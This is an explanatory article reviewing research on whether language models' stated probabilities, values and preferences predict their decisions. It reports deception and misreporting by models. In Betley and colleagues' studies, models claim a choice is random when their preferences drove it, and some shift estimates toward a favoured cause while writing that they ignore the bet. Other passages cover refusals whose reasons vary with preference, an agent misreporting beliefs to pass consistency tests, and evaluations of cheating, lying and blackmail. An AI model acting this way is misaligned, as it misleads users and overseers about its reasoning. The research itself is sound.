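Some of the failures of sufficiency may also come from this random variation. Suppose a model's estimates for two patients would average 40% and 20% over many attempts, but it happens to give 30% for both. If it then diagnoses the first patient and clears the second, its decisions contain information that its reports lack, even though it has one steady estimate of each patient's risk. The answers in these experiments varied enough for this to happen often. A fairer test would treat the stated probability as a noisy measurement of the belief.

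### One hidden number and sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder take that approach. (Bryan Wilder is also an author of the Yamin study, so the two are not fully independent.) For each case they assume a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the latent belief, which influences every answer. When asked for a probability, the model should give figures that scatter around *z*. When asked for a yes-or-no decision, it should act with a probability given by

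logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ·logit(*z*), with *β*ⱼ > 0.

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *j* labels the question. The model's cut-off for a question is the value of *z* at which it is equally likely to act or not, where logit(*z*) = −*α*ⱼ/*β*ⱼ. The slope *β*ⱼ describes how sharply its behaviour changes there. For example, with a cut-off of one third and a slope of 4, a model would act 76% of the time when *z* is 40% and 16% of the time when *z* is 25%. With a slope of 1, those figures would be 57% and 40%, so knowing the model's belief would help much less in predicting its action.

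The formula is deliberately restricted so that a higher *z* always makes action more likely, as a stronger belief should. If researchers could decode *z* however they liked, a single number could in principle encode any pattern of answers.

Smolin and Wilder asked nine models sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. In the first, they asked whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. In the second, they gave the models transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and asked whether to vote a particular player out. In the third, they described two versions of a social science experiment and asked about decisions that depended on which version would produce the higher average result.

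Three of the sixteen questions asked how likely the event was: once as a number, once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as a choice between ranges. One asked for a plain decision. The other twelve came in matched triplets, each presenting the same decision in three ways.

### One decision in three forms

The kidney disease decision described earlier, with its cut-off of 1/(*r* + 1), is the triplet for *r* = 2. Here *r* is both the number of points the bet can win and how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

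| Framing | Stated chance of 40% | Stated chance of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Screen at 33.3% or above | 40% is above the cut-off: screen | 25% is below it: don't screen |
| Win 2 or lose 1 | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.2: accept | 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25: decline |
| Missed case costs 2, false alarm costs 1 | Not screening costs 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, screening costs 0.6: screen | Not screening costs 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, screening costs 0.75: don't screen |

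A consistent model therefore acts in all three versions at 40% and in none at 25%. If it screens the 40% patient under the explicit rule but declines the bet, it may still be using the same estimate with a stricter cut-off for bets. To find out, researchers need to test the model on many patients with different levels of risk.

Smolin and Wilder also used *r* = 4, 9 and 19, which put the cut-off at 20%, 10% and 5%. This let them check whether a model's actual cut-off changed to match the instructions.

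### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases and used the rest to fit the formula for each question. For each case they had set aside, they estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and predicted all thirteen decisions. Then they reversed the procedure and predicted the answers about likelihood from the decisions.

They scored the predictions with the concordance index. For yes-or-no decisions, the index compares pairs of patients, one whom the model chose to screen and one whom it didn't. It is the share of pairs in which the prediction gave the screened patient the higher chance of being screened. Guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained about 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

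The most impressive results concern questions that played no part in the fitting. The researchers fitted the formula on two of the framings and predicted decisions in the remaining one, or fitted it on two domains and predicted the third. To do this, they had to assume that the model would take a new instruction at face value:

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = *α* + *β*·[logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*ⱼ)],

where *τ*ⱼ is the cut-off that the instruction implies, and *α* and *β* stay the same throughout. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly and explained about 60 to 80% of their variation. For weaker models, accuracy dropped considerably. An observer can predict a weak model's bets after watching it bet, but can't work them out from how it follows explicit cut-offs.

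With the best models, a user can get most of this benefit by asking for a single probability instead of collecting all sixteen answers. The stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers, measured as improvement over guessing. For example, if guessing scored 0.50 and a prediction from all the other answers scored 0.90, a prediction from the stated probability would score at least 0.86, which is 0.36 of the 0.40 improvement. The stated probabilities of weak models were noticeably poorer summaries of their other answers.

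The weaker models go wrong by straying from the cut-offs they were given. The fitted cut-offs for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the study, were closest to the instructed ones in all three framings. Those for Qwen3 32B were further off, and those for Gemma 3 4B further still. Models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action described another way. So a weak model's stated probabilities can help predict which of two patients it is more likely to screen, but they are a poor guide to how high the probability must be before it screens a patient.

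These results also help with the noise in Yamin and colleagues' test. When Smolin and Wilder checked sufficiency using their inferred belief instead of one stated probability, only small violations remained in the capable models, below 5% on their scale. However, they inferred that belief from all sixteen answers, including the decision being tested, which makes sufficiency easier to satisfy. They also measured violations differently, so their figures can't be compared directly with those for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

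A more basic reason for caution about the high scores is that every prompt told the model to write its reasoning before answering. A model that has to screen patients above a 20% risk will naturally write down an estimate of the risk and compare it with 20%. The agreement between separate conversations is still informative, because the model has to reach a similar estimate each time. But that agreement may not carry over to tasks in which nothing prompts the model to think about probabilities. That would fit the evidence on wording, where reasoning made models steady on gambles with stated odds and much less steady on advice and shopping.

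### Bets against the model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and three smaller open models. The main experiment used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers asked each model how likely each event was, then let it bet up to $100 on either side in a market.

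A bettor should bet on Yes if their own probability is higher than the market's, and on No if it is lower. For example, someone who believes 60% should bet on Yes when the market probability is 45%. In every version of the experiment, each model chose the side that fitted its forecast at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually chose the opposite side. All but one of the models picked the right side in every market on a fair coin toss, so they could mostly do the arithmetic.

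The mismatch may partly come from how the researchers measured belief. In one version, the model had to reply with only T or F, and the researchers took its relative probabilities for the two letters as its confidence. This measure can differ greatly from the probability the model would give the event. A model that thinks an event has a 30% chance may answer F almost every time, so its measured confidence would be near zero. If the market price is 20%, the model should bet on Yes, but that bet would appear to contradict its measured belief. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that poor methods of measuring confidence may produce some of the inconsistencies. However, the mismatch remained when they asked for probabilities in words.

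The model also saw the market price when it bet but not when it gave its forecast, though the betting prompt told it to form its own estimate first. A sensible forecaster might revise an estimate after seeing what others think, but moving only part of the way towards the price doesn't change which side to bet on. Someone who goes from 60% to 50% after seeing a price of 45% should still bet on Yes, but bet less. Revision matters more when it brings the estimate very close to the price, because the prompt required a bet and a little noise could then decide which side the model took.

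Noise alone would make a model choose the wrong side at most about half the time, so it can't explain why the GPT models did so more often than not. Their choices were also far from random, since each model mostly bet on the same side whether Pal and colleagues told it to maximise its average winnings or to follow a more cautious rule. A fixed habit, such as favouring Yes, could produce this pattern. The full prompt in their paper includes a worked example of a bet on Yes but none of a bet on No, which may have encouraged such a habit. If so, the models did fail to use their forecasts, but a better prompt might reduce that failure.

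Smolin and Wilder removed most of these complications. Their prompts gave the same evidence for the forecast and the bet, stated the payoffs directly and showed no market price. They also gave a model credit if its decisions changed with its belief, even if it used the wrong cut-off. Their strongest models were newer, and no model appears in both studies, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from the task. Running a current model on the Metaculus questions, with the market price in both prompts, would help separate the two.

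Pal and colleagues' other experiments are closer to the test of monotonicity and show less disagreement. They gave models 400 trivia questions and a search tool to use when unsure. Most models searched more when their confidence was lower, but the relationship was moderate, and some combinations of model and measurement showed none. When a user challenged an answer, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fairly consistently defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less reliably. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it kept 40% of its correct answers under challenge and 43% of its wrong ones.

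Better-calibrated models behaved only slightly more consistently, with an average rank correlation of 0.17. The correlation with task performance was 0.51. Each figure behind these averages comes from at most seven models, and with seven, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance. So the data support the claim that calibration doesn't guarantee consistency, but they can't show that the two are unrelated.

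### Refusing to abstain

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that the design of the Metaculus experiment can't explain. Models could answer each question or abstain. They earned one point for a correct answer, lost *λ* points for a wrong one, and scored zero for abstaining. For a model with confidence *c*, the expected score from answering is *c* − *λ*(1 − *c*), so it should answer only if *c* is at least *λ*/(1 + *λ*). With a penalty of 10, the cut-off is about 91%. A model that is 70% sure would lose 2.3 points on average by answering.

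Ten models almost never abstained, even when the penalty reached 100. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, so higher confidence does not explain why they kept answering. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models' choices matched the rule in only 12 to 62% of cases at penalties of 10 or more. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

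Some of these failures are minor. Gemini 3 Flash reported 89% confidence on average, just under the cut-off for a penalty of 10. GPT-5 nano reported 51%, far below the cut-off, but still answered. When the researchers applied the rule to GPT-5 nano's stated confidence, its average score (scaled by the size of the penalty) rose from −0.69 to almost zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose less, from −0.78 to −0.46, because it was highly confident in many wrong answers. A developer can therefore get better decisions by asking the model for a probability and having ordinary software apply the cut-off, but only if the probabilities are reasonably well calibrated.

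DeepSeek V3.2 appears in both this study and Smolin and Wilder's, so the age of the models doesn't fully explain the difference. In Wang and colleagues' experiment without extended reasoning, the model's choices matched the rule in 18% of cases at high penalties. One likely cause is that training and the usual tests reward models for answering, so they tend to answer despite the stated penalty. Deciding whether to screen a patient doesn't conflict with that tendency, because either decision answers the question.

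The two studies also covered opposite ends of the probability scale. Smolin and Wilder's cut-offs were all one third or lower, so their models had to act on fairly weak evidence. Wang and colleagues' higher penalties required models to hold back unless they were almost certain. A model that is generally inclined to act could do well in the first study and badly in the second.

Yamin and colleagues' conditions would not reveal this problem. A model that always answers meets sufficiency, since an action that never varies carries no information, and it also meets the weak form of monotonicity. The conditions assume nothing about the model's preferences, so they can't be used to distinguish a model that ignores a penalty from one that considers it but gives it little weight. To detect the failure, researchers have to state the payoffs and check whether the cut-off moves with them.

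### What a good prediction leaves open

A latent variable can predict behaviour very well without being a belief. A website could add up a patient's risk factors, display a probability and recommend screening above whatever cut-off the user enters. One number would predict everything it does, and it would meet both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions, but few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. Language models are more impressive because the same simple formula works for kidney disease, Werewolf and social science experiments. An interpretationist would count that breadth in favour of belief, while a representationalist would still want to know whether anything inside the model corresponds to *z*. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

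Good predictions don't show that a model is honest either. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs on purpose and still pass their tests by making its decisions fit the false reports.

The experiments also involve single decisions about events with two possible outcomes, whereas a doctor often has to choose among several diagnoses, order a test, and change the plan when the result arrives. A single probability can't represent beliefs about five diseases, and these studies don't show whether a model would still act on its early estimate twenty steps into a long task. The payoffs were also hypothetical.

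The most relevant result for the idea of fragmented belief is that Smolin and Wilder's predictions barely improved, for any model in any domain, when they gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one. A second number would have helped if, say, one estimate guided a model's forecasts and another guided its bets. But each of the sixteen prompts set out the full case and asked a direct question about it. The test would therefore have missed fragmentation in a model that used a patient's risk factors when answering these prompts but overlooked them when drafting a discharge letter.

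## Do a model's stated values and preferences predict its choices?

In most experiments on stated probabilities, researchers told models how many points each outcome was worth, so they didn't need to know what the models wanted. Other researchers ask models what they value or prefer and then observe their choices. The agreement between stated values or preferences and choices ranges from almost perfect to none, largely because researchers differ in how they ask and in what they count as a choice.

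*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that Gu, Wang and Han (2025) found substantial divergence between stated and revealed preferences. In one test, they asked a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then told it that it controlled a trolley heading for five people, and asked whether it should switch to a track where one person would die. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the second question is as hypothetical as the first, so the answer doesn't reveal a preference. Another of the prompts, which Nottingham criticises in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, told the model that it was Peter, an attractive man earning $80,000 a year, so its choices in that role are weak evidence about the default Assistant.

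### Two rankings of sixteen values

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed with those their choices favoured. The sixteen values include truthfulness, privacy, protection and creativity. They come from a list that Chiu and colleagues compiled from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

For the stated ranking, the researchers asked each model to compare every pair of values in the abstract, and ranked the values by the share of comparisons they won. For the revealed ranking, they gave the model 3,000 dilemmas. For example, an AI system monitoring a clinical trial might have to decide whether to report a lie or save a life by letting the lie continue. Each action was labeled with the values it served. Choosing an action counted as a win for its values and a loss for the other action's values. The researchers turned the wins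 and losses into a ranking using the Elo system, which is best known for rating chess players.

The researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, *ρ*. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with four values:

| Value | Stated rank | Rank in dilemmas | Difference (*d*) | *d*² |
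|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Privacy | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Protection | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Creativity | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

When there are no ties, the formula for *n* values is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The squared differences add up to 6, so *ρ* = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. If the rankings had differed only by a swap of two adjacent items, *ρ* would have been 0.8. With sixteen values, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in twenty, so a correlation of 0.2 is hard to distinguish from no relationship.

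### Room for "it depends"

Mahajan and colleagues first forced models to choose in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas. The correlation between the two varied widely across models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers then let models answer the comparisons with "equal" or "it depends", left those answers out of the ranking, and kept the dilemmas forced. Correlations rose markedly, to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. With this change, more capable models also tended to show closer agreement (*ρ* = 0.58 across sixteen models), which they had not done when both the comparisons and the dilemmas were forced.

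The researchers dropped a comparison whenever the stated answer was neutral, without looking at the dilemmas, so the rule doesn't guarantee that stated values and choices will agree. Leaving out neutral answers can also remove noise. Suppose the model in the table is sure only that creativity comes last, and ordered the other three values arbitrarily because it had to choose. If it can answer "it depends", those three tie for first place, with an average rank of 2. The correlation then rises from 0.4 to 0.77 (using the version of the formula that allows for ties), although the model's behaviour has not changed.

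But the same step can hide a real conflict. The model in the table puts protection first when it acts. If it does so reliably, "it depends" is a poor description of its priorities, and its score improves because the neutral answer removes the comparison where its words and choices differ. Researchers could distinguish these cases using dilemmas that set protection against truthfulness. A model with no general view should choose each about equally often or vary its choices with the details, while one that nearly always chooses protection has a preference it didn't state. Mahajan and colleagues recommend modelling neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them.

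The rankings exclude neutral answers, which models gave to between 48% and 100% of the abstract comparisons, so even the most decisive model's ranking used only about half of the comparisons. The change in wording may also have contributed to the rise. The forced version reproduced an earlier protocol and asked questions such as which of two values is "more important to uphold". The new questions asked which value should take priority when the two conflict, which is closer to the situation in a dilemma.

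When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models, including versions of Mistral 3 8B, gave neutral answers almost every time. If a model picks a side in only 2% of 3,000 dilemmas, just 60 choices remain for ranking sixteen values, and the ranking is mostly noise. The drop is therefore weak evidence that models act against their stated values, and better evidence that forced dilemmas produce decisions many models would not otherwise make. Outside an experiment, though, a model can't always abstain. An agent that finds a lie in a clinical trial may be able to ask a supervisor what to do, but doing nothing would let the lie continue.

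### Reminding a model of its own ranking

If a model's choices depart from its stated values because the dilemma distracts it from them, a reminder should help. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking into the developer's part of the prompt, defined each value, and told the model always to favour the higher-ranked one. A few small models improved modestly, but many models did worse, including those in the Claude family. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that similar prompts improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

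The scoring limits how much a reminder can improve measured agreement. An action can count as a win for several values, so if creativity often appears alongside truthfulness, a model that always follows truthfulness will also give creativity many wins. The model also had to work out which values each action served, and its answers may have differed from the labels assigned by another language model. Even a model that followed the ranking perfectly could therefore have a correlation well below 1. These problems also affect the results without a reminder, so they don't explain why the reminder often made agreement worse. One possible reason is that a list of sixteen ranked principles is hard to apply to a complicated case.

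### From advice to effort

Preferences about particular things are easier to test than abstract values because the same items can appear in both the question and the task. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models' preferences among 72 entities that could receive donations. They asked each model which entity it preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs, five times per pair. They also had the models rank 36 of the entities directly, which produced nearly the same order (*ρ* of 0.91 or 0.92).

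They then checked, in separate conversations, whether these preferences affected what the models did. The results below come from the February 2026 version of the study.

| Behaviour | Relationship with stated preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to give to | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities (0.57 to 0.83) |
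| Accuracy on reading questions | Higher for preferred entities in two models, lower in one, no clear effect in two |
| Solving longer tasks with tools | No detectable effect in any model |

The correlations for advice are so high partly because the researchers averaged over many answers. Each entity's score combines 355 comparisons (71 opponents, five times each), so most random variation cancels out. A correlation of 0.98 between such scores doesn't mean that an observer could predict 98% of individual recommendations. To reduce refusals, the prompt also acknowledged that the donation decision was subjective, and the researchers note that this may have given the models permission to use their own preferences. In a revised abstract, Slama and colleagues later reported the same main findings in an experiment with simulated users whose priorities matched or conflicted with the model's preferences.

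The refusals are more surprising, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. The reasons they gave also changed with the entity, which a user who reads only one refusal can't notice. Three models described donating as a personal decision in nearly all refusals about the most-preferred entities, but cited neutrality in more than a quarter of refusals about the least-preferred ones.

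To test performance, Slama and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular entity. The clearest positive case was a model whose accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least-preferred entities to 89.5% for its most-preferred, a difference of about 64 questions out of 9,427. This model's rank correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.64, which can be misleading on its own because it measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference and can be high even when the rise is tiny.

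The longer tasks included puzzles that require web searches and exercises in computer security. For these, the researchers used only each model's five favourite and five least favourite entities. If a model solved half of the tasks, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be roughly 4 percentage points for the 53 search tasks and 7 points for the 16 security tasks, which is too large to detect an effect as small as the one on the reading questions.

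Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed a more sensitive test of effort. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people of various nationalities or adopting various policies. From these choices they estimated each outcome's utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of choices not used to estimate them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for a supposed competition, whose sponsor would fund a specified outcome if their entry won. Language models acting as judges compared pairs of entries without seeing the outcomes.

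| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly preferred outcome against a dispreferred one | 51.2% (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6) |
| Explicit plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% (71.8 to 81.8) |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1 to 65.7) |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% (35.7 to 45.3) |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, even though the plea shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better essays than a competition with nothing at stake. Widening the gap in utility between the outcomes did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the coherent preferences models express when choosing between outcomes do not act as incentives.

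That conclusion depends partly on what the models believed. Someone who cares about saving lives won't write a better essay for a sponsor they think is imaginary. The models did respond to harmful causes, so they didn't ignore the sponsor entirely, but training to avoid assisting with harm could produce that effect whether or not a model believed the story. A model might also think that it should do equally good work whoever benefits. If a doctor prefers some patients to others but treats them all with the same care, we don't conclude that her preferences are unreal.

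### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues gave models' choices consequences by requiring the models to do the task they chose. A model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then started work. The researchers define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one kind of task over another, so their results don't depend on whether models enjoy or dislike anything.

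In one experiment, twenty models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures to Celsius. Among tasks that required similar amounts of text, the models generally picked the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. A preference for accuracy could also produce this pattern, because there are many chances to make a mistake in an alphabetical list of 160 words and few in writing metaphors.

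In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They favoured questions where a good answer could really help and avoided those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers put this aversion at 310 Elo points. By the usual formula, 1/(1 + 10^(310/400)), models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. This seems to conflict with the honesty that developers try to instil, although declining to answer is different from answering dishonestly.

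When told that they could write about whatever they liked, the models mostly produced contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and attention. The researchers used the models' free writing to construct questions that called for similar writing. When the models later chose between these and questions that people had really asked, nearly every model's favourites were constructed ones. The models therefore showed a similar preference in two quite different procedures, though they may simply favour prompts that they find easy to answer.

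The researchers did not ask for separate stated preferences, so their results can't show whether a model's descriptions of its tastes would have predicted these choices. The results do weaken one explanation for the gaps others have found between models' statements and their choices, which is that models have no stable preferences to describe. The consequences were real only in a limited sense. A model that chose 80 conversions had to write them, but it is unclear whether this burdens a model the way an hour of dull work burdens a person.

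### Generous in isolation, selfish in games

Choices often involve several aims at once. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares how models respond to simple economic questions and to games in which a player's own interests compete with those of others and the environment. The fifteen sets of questions resemble questionnaires, but most ask for choices, such as how to divide money. The study therefore compares preferences revealed in simple and complicated settings more than it tests whether stated preferences match choices.

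The researchers described both kinds of choice using one formula:

*U* = *θ*ₘ[(1 − *θ*ₐ)*X* + *θ*ₐ*Y*] − *θ*ₑ|*X* − *Y*| + *θ*ₙ*E*.

*X* is the player's own money, *Y* is the partner's money, and *E* is the benefit to the environment. The weights *θ*ₘ, *θ*ₑ and *θ*ₙ measure how much the player cares about money, inequality and the environment, respectively. The altruism weight *θ*ₐ is the share of concern about money that goes to the partner, so at 0 the player is purely selfish and at 0.5 the player values both players' money equally.

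In one game, players can contribute tokens to a common project. Suppose each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to the giver and 0.9 to the partner, so the giver loses 0.6 and the partner gains 0.9. A player with altruism weight *θ*ₐ who cares only about how much money each player gets should contribute if −0.6(1 − *θ*ₐ) + 0.9*θ*ₐ is positive, which requires *θ*ₐ above 0.4. A player with a weight of 0.5 would contribute everything, and one with a weight near 0 would contribute nothing.

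In the simple questions, the three models tested, from the Gemma, Muse and Qwen families, gave the partner's money about as much weight as their own. In all three games, their estimated altruism weight was close to zero, and they gave the environment much less weight than in the questions. Abels and colleagues allowed for short-sighted planning, repeated moves and random mistakes when estimating these weights, so that they would not mistake poor play for selfishness. They also used the weights from the simple questions to predict the final round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. All three models earned more for themselves than predicted in every game.

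The weights and habits estimated from one game helped predict choices in the others, so the choices in the games were not arbitrary. Still, the two settings differed in more than complexity. Several of the environmental questions concerned real causes, such as retiring European emission permits, while the games reported the environment as a number of abstract units. The partner in each game was also a fixed rule described in the prompt, so the model had less reason to share, as in the dictator games that hid the social context. When a persona gave models explicit priorities, their choices in both settings broadly followed them.

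### Preferences that shape answers silently

In the studies so far, the user usually asked for a choice or a piece of work without saying what role the model's own preferences should play. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied cases where the user wants them kept out. They asked models how much they liked each of 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles, on a scale from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a user described a group of friends who couldn't agree on a plan and asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random.

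GPT-5.5 picked the activities it had rated highly much more often, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it. With a tool that showed the current time to the microsecond, GPT-5.5 could easily have chosen at random, for example by picking the first activity if the last digit was even. But models often checked the time before making up the rule, and GPT-5.5's correlation fell only to 0.53. With a coin-flipping tool, it fell to 0.14, probably because heads naturally means the first option. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at the highest reasoning setting, but did at lower ones.

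The models usually told the user that the choice was random, so a rating from a separate conversation was a better guide to the choice than the explanation given with it. It is hard to give a simple answer to whether models' words predict their actions when two statements by the same model about the same choice can differ so much in how well they predict it. The ratings may partly reflect what the model thinks would be good for the user, since they correlate strongly with separate ratings of that. For most models, though, their own stated likings predicted the choices better than their ratings of what would be good for the user.

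Betley and colleagues also found bias in factual estimates. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that, because of a bet, the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own typical answer without the bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. The Claude models often kept adjusting their estimate until it reached the good side, while writing in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet. Gemini and Qwen models more often disclosed these adjustments.

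Preferences can also affect a model's forecasts. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, Claude's developer, than when the user named another company. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The differences were small, but they make it harder to use stated probabilities as a measure of belief. If a preference affects the probability a model reports, a decision that matches that probability may only show that the same preference influenced both.

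### Why agreement falls away

In these studies, models' choices match their stated preferences most closely when the task resembles the question about preferences. The models Slama and colleagues tested ranked entities in almost the same order whether asked which they preferred or which a user should support. Those preferences predicted refusals less well and barely predicted the accuracy of answers. Abels and colleagues found that choices in simple questions did not carry over well to games, and Zhou and Ackerman found no effect when a preferred outcome was only a reward for good writing.

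One explanation for the correlation of 0.98 is that similar prompts produce similar text. "Which of these do you prefer?" and "Which of these should I donate to?" both ask for one of two names, and a model that associates warmer language with one name will tend to give that name both times. If so, the correlation is evidence of how the model responds to names, and we can explain it without supposing that the model wants anything.

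Some of the evidence is hard to explain this way. In Betley and colleagues' experiment with activities, the model's numerical ratings predicted its choices even though the prompt for the choices told it to ignore its preferences. Researchers in the MATS fellowship programme on AI safety looked for a common cause inside two models. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict which of two tasks each would choose, and found a pattern that tracked preferences as they shifted across prompts and situations. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, strengthening or weakening the pattern changed the choices. This suggests that choices between tasks, at least, depend on something more general than the wording of a single question.

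Using the same wording in the preference questions and the task is also not enough to produce an effect. Zhou and Ackerman's writing prompts named the same kinds of outcome as their preference questions, but the outcomes made no difference to the writing. In the questions, the model chose between outcomes, while in the writing competition it could bring one about only by writing well.

An exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests that even this difference may not be the whole explanation. They told models to send money to a named recipient with a tool that always failed, and counted how many times the models tried before giving up. This task is very different from rating recipients, and the models couldn't choose the recipient, yet they tried more times for recipients they had rated highly. The correlations were 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini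 3.1 Pro. The sample of recipients was small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results don't fit a simple rule that preferences matter less the less a task resembles asking about them.

A better explanation may be that preferences affect behaviour when the instructions leave something open. A request for donation advice doesn't specify which entity to favour, and an instruction to send money doesn't specify how many failures to put up with, so a preference can affect what the model does. A reading question has a right answer, which models have been heavily trained to find. Slama and colleagues likewise suggest that training to be helpful may suppress the effect of preferences on performance. Writing is harder to explain this way, because the pleas for effort show that the models could have done better. Zhou and Ackerman could test the explanation by making the favoured outcome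 the subject of the work, for instance by asking for grant abstracts for causes that the model likes and dislikes. If the abstracts for favoured causes were better, the original incentives may have failed because the models treated the prize as irrelevant to the job.

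## Can a model predict its own behaviour?

A model can tell a user that a choice was random when its preferences influenced that choice. Developers would still like to ask a model what it would do, because they can test only a small fraction of the situations it will meet. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would give in to a user, cheat or misuse a tool, and compared the answers with how often the models actually did so. The models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about AI agents in general. Yet other researchers have found that models can correctly describe tendencies they acquired in training. Both findings can be right, because the experiments tested different kinds of self-knowledge.

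### Scoring a self-prediction

Blandfort and Pawar used nine behavioural evaluations, covering demographic bias, accuracy on exam questions, giving up correct answers under pressure, cheating for points, lying under pressure, misusing tools, breaking an airline's booking policy, handing customers over to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail. They tested twelve model setups from six labs. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning.

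Each evaluation measures a model's behaviour under several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and then the user insists that a different option is correct. The model's rate for that subject is the share of its correct answers that it abandons.

The researchers scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. Suppose a model abandons 10% of its correct answers in history, 30% in physics and 50% in law. If it predicts 40%, 50% and 60%, the correlation is 1 because the predictions rise in step with the measured rates, even though they are all too high. The researchers measured that kind of error separately. They gave a score of zero to a model that predicted the same figure for every subject, because such predictions don't indicate where it is more likely to abandon correct answers.

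When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B in how many of 100 such situations it would give in and change its answer, it said 0 for every subject. They then showed it the questions it had faced, one at a time, and asked it to predict its response to each. These predictions had a correlation of +0.20 with the rates at which it had actually changed its answers. The average rate for the other models had a correlation of +0.37 with Llama's actual rates.

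Neither figure is strong evidence on its own, because both cover only 23 subjects. With so few, a correlation must reach about 0.41 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The study's main results are more reliable because they average over as many as 93 combinations of model and evaluation.

### Knowing oneself or knowing AI assistants

Even a high correlation between a model's predictions and its behaviour would not show self-knowledge. A person can correctly predict that a marathon would tire them more than a walk, but the same prediction would be right about almost anyone. Models also resemble each other. They tend to do worse in the same exam subjects, for example, so a model could predict its own results from general information about how AI assistants perform.

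Blandfort and Pawar therefore added three controls. They predicted each model's behaviour from its answers to the same questions asked about "capable AI agents in general", from other models' answers about themselves, and from other models' measured behaviour. If a model has knowledge specific to itself, its answers about itself should contain information about its behaviour that these controls lack.

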